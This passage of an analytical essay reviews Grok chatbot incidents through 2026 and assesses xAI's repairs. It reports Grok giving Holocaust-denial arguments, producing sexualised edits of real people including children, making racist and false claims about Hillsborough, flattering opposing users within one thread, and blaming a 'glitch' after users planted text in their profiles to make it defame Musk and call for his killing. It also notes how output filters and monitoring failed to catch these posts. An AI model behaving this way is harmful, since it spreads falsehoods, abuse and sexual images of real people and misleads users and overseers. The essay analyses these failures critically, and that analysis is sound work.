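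In December somebody asked Grok whether it would destroy Musk's brain or kill the world's 16 million Jews. Grok chose to kill the Jews, according to Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk*. It explained that 16 million was far below its threshold of about half the world's population. Gizmodo notes that the reply has since disappeared from X. The answer is appalling, but that reasoning depends on the number of people, not on their being Jewish. On this evidence, the fault looks more like an absurd estimate of Musk's importance than antisemitism, though asking the same question about other groups of a similar size would show whether antisemitism played a part.

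#### Holocaust denial

Grok's November 2025 post in French about Auschwitz is harder to separate from the July episode. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reports that a user had asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok replied that the plans of the crematoria showed ventilation suited to disinfection, not mass murder. Adamson (2025) reports that Grok also listed Jewish public figures.

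The Auschwitz post resembled the July posts in subject and also appeared in a public thread, but its style was different. Grok's posts of 8 July were full of slang and jokes, as one would expect from a bot told to be engaging and match the tone of a thread. The Auschwitz post imitated a technical argument of the kind deniers have used for decades. That suggests a bad source, or something the model had learned in training, more than the restored instructions. The post was closer to Grok's reply of May 2025, which questioned the figure of six million murdered Jews. xAI had not found a lasting remedy for that kind of error.

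#### Sexual images

From December 2025, users got Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or partly undressed. Masnick and Bode write that Musk helped promote the trend by asking for such a picture with his own face in it. He later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block the chatbot. According to PBS, a January statement on X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing where this was illegal.

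This failure involved a different part of the product and happened without a faulty software update. Grok was doing what users asked, and xAI had not set strict enough limits. As in July, Grok readily complied with abusive requests in public.

#### "Vulgar" replies

The closest repetition of the July 2025 posts came in March 2026, when X users asked Grok for "vulgar" comments and told it not to hold back. It responded with racist and profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Football supporters used the same method against rival clubs. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, although inquests in 2016 had found that the victims were unlawfully killed. It also blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster in reply to a Celtic supporter's account.

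*Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes these replies and reports that, when users objected, Grok answered that football fans were not a protected group under British hate speech law and that its words were an "exaggerated response" to a request for banter. Musk wrote that weekend, "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe."

Two days after that post, Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, appeared before a parliamentary committee. He admitted that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and said engineers were investigating "to ensure it doesn't happen again" (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*).

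These users openly asked for abuse, so the March replies can be explained without an instruction to match the tone of a thread. They fit Musk's description of a bot that was "too compliant" better than xAI's account of three bad lines in Grok's instructions. They also closely resemble the Polish replies of July 2025, in which Grok insulted politicians on opposing sides for whoever asked. Removing the old instructions had not stopped Grok from complying with such requests.

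#### Text planted in user profiles

On 11 August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of watching child sexual abuse material and posted a call for his assassination. Users had put those words in their profiles and then got Grok to repeat them. Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that a model will read, to steer its answer. Grok's explanations of its own behaviour are no more reliable than they were in 2025, but an earlier IBTimes UK report also describes users exploiting their profiles in this way.

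Grok was copying text here, whereas in the July posts it was matching a political mood, and its call to kill Musk does not show that it had adopted a view about him. But this failure is a useful test of the filter xAI announced on 8 July 2025. The accusation and the call for murder were short, explicit and about a named person, so software that checked Grok's finished replies should have caught them easily.

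#### The replies of November 2026

Some of the later evidence is encouraging. On 8 November 2026 Musk replied to a racist meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and another user asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes and quoted posts in which the account's owner had written that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment" and that "Nazis are sounding better by the day". It added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before.

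This answer was specific, gave its evidence and embarrassed Grok's owner, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that Grok always takes Musk's side. But Musk had earlier tagged Grok to ask whether the meme's claims were true, and it had rated them "mostly accurate". Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, calls the meme's claims about slavery racist myths. Musk and the other user each got an answer that suited them, within a few hours and in the same conversation. Grok recognised a declared Nazi from his own words but did not object to his version of history. The ADL had found a similar weakness a year earlier, when models failed to challenge hateful material they were given.

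### Which repairs worked?

Removing the old instructions seems to have fixed the specific fault xAI described. The public bot has been running since 12 July 2025 with a very large number of users, many of whom would have shared any new praise of Hitler. But the model also changed in the same week, so the removal may not be the only cause of the improvement. The lines about Grok's identity also seem to have ended the "Hitler" answers, although nobody appears to have published repeated tests of that question.

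xAI's attempt to block hate speech before Grok posted it failed, at least in March 2026, when some requests produced openly racist replies. Harris noticed that other requests, for "vulgar" comments, got no response, so xAI may have blocked certain words. Publishing the prompts was an improvement, but the practice lapsed about four months after the apology, and xAI has not explained why.

Outsiders cannot check whether xAI ran the additional tests it promised before each release. Retesting Grok on the July threads may well have succeeded and still missed all the later problems, because none of those threads would have asked about crematoria in French or told Grok to read out a user's profile.

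Two incidents add a little evidence about monitoring. The post about Auschwitz was still on X two days later, and in March 2026 X deleted offensive replies after Sky News pointed them out. xAI had promised a round-the-clock team in May 2025 and better monitoring tools in July. Either the team and tools did not detect these posts, or nobody acted on them until outsiders complained.
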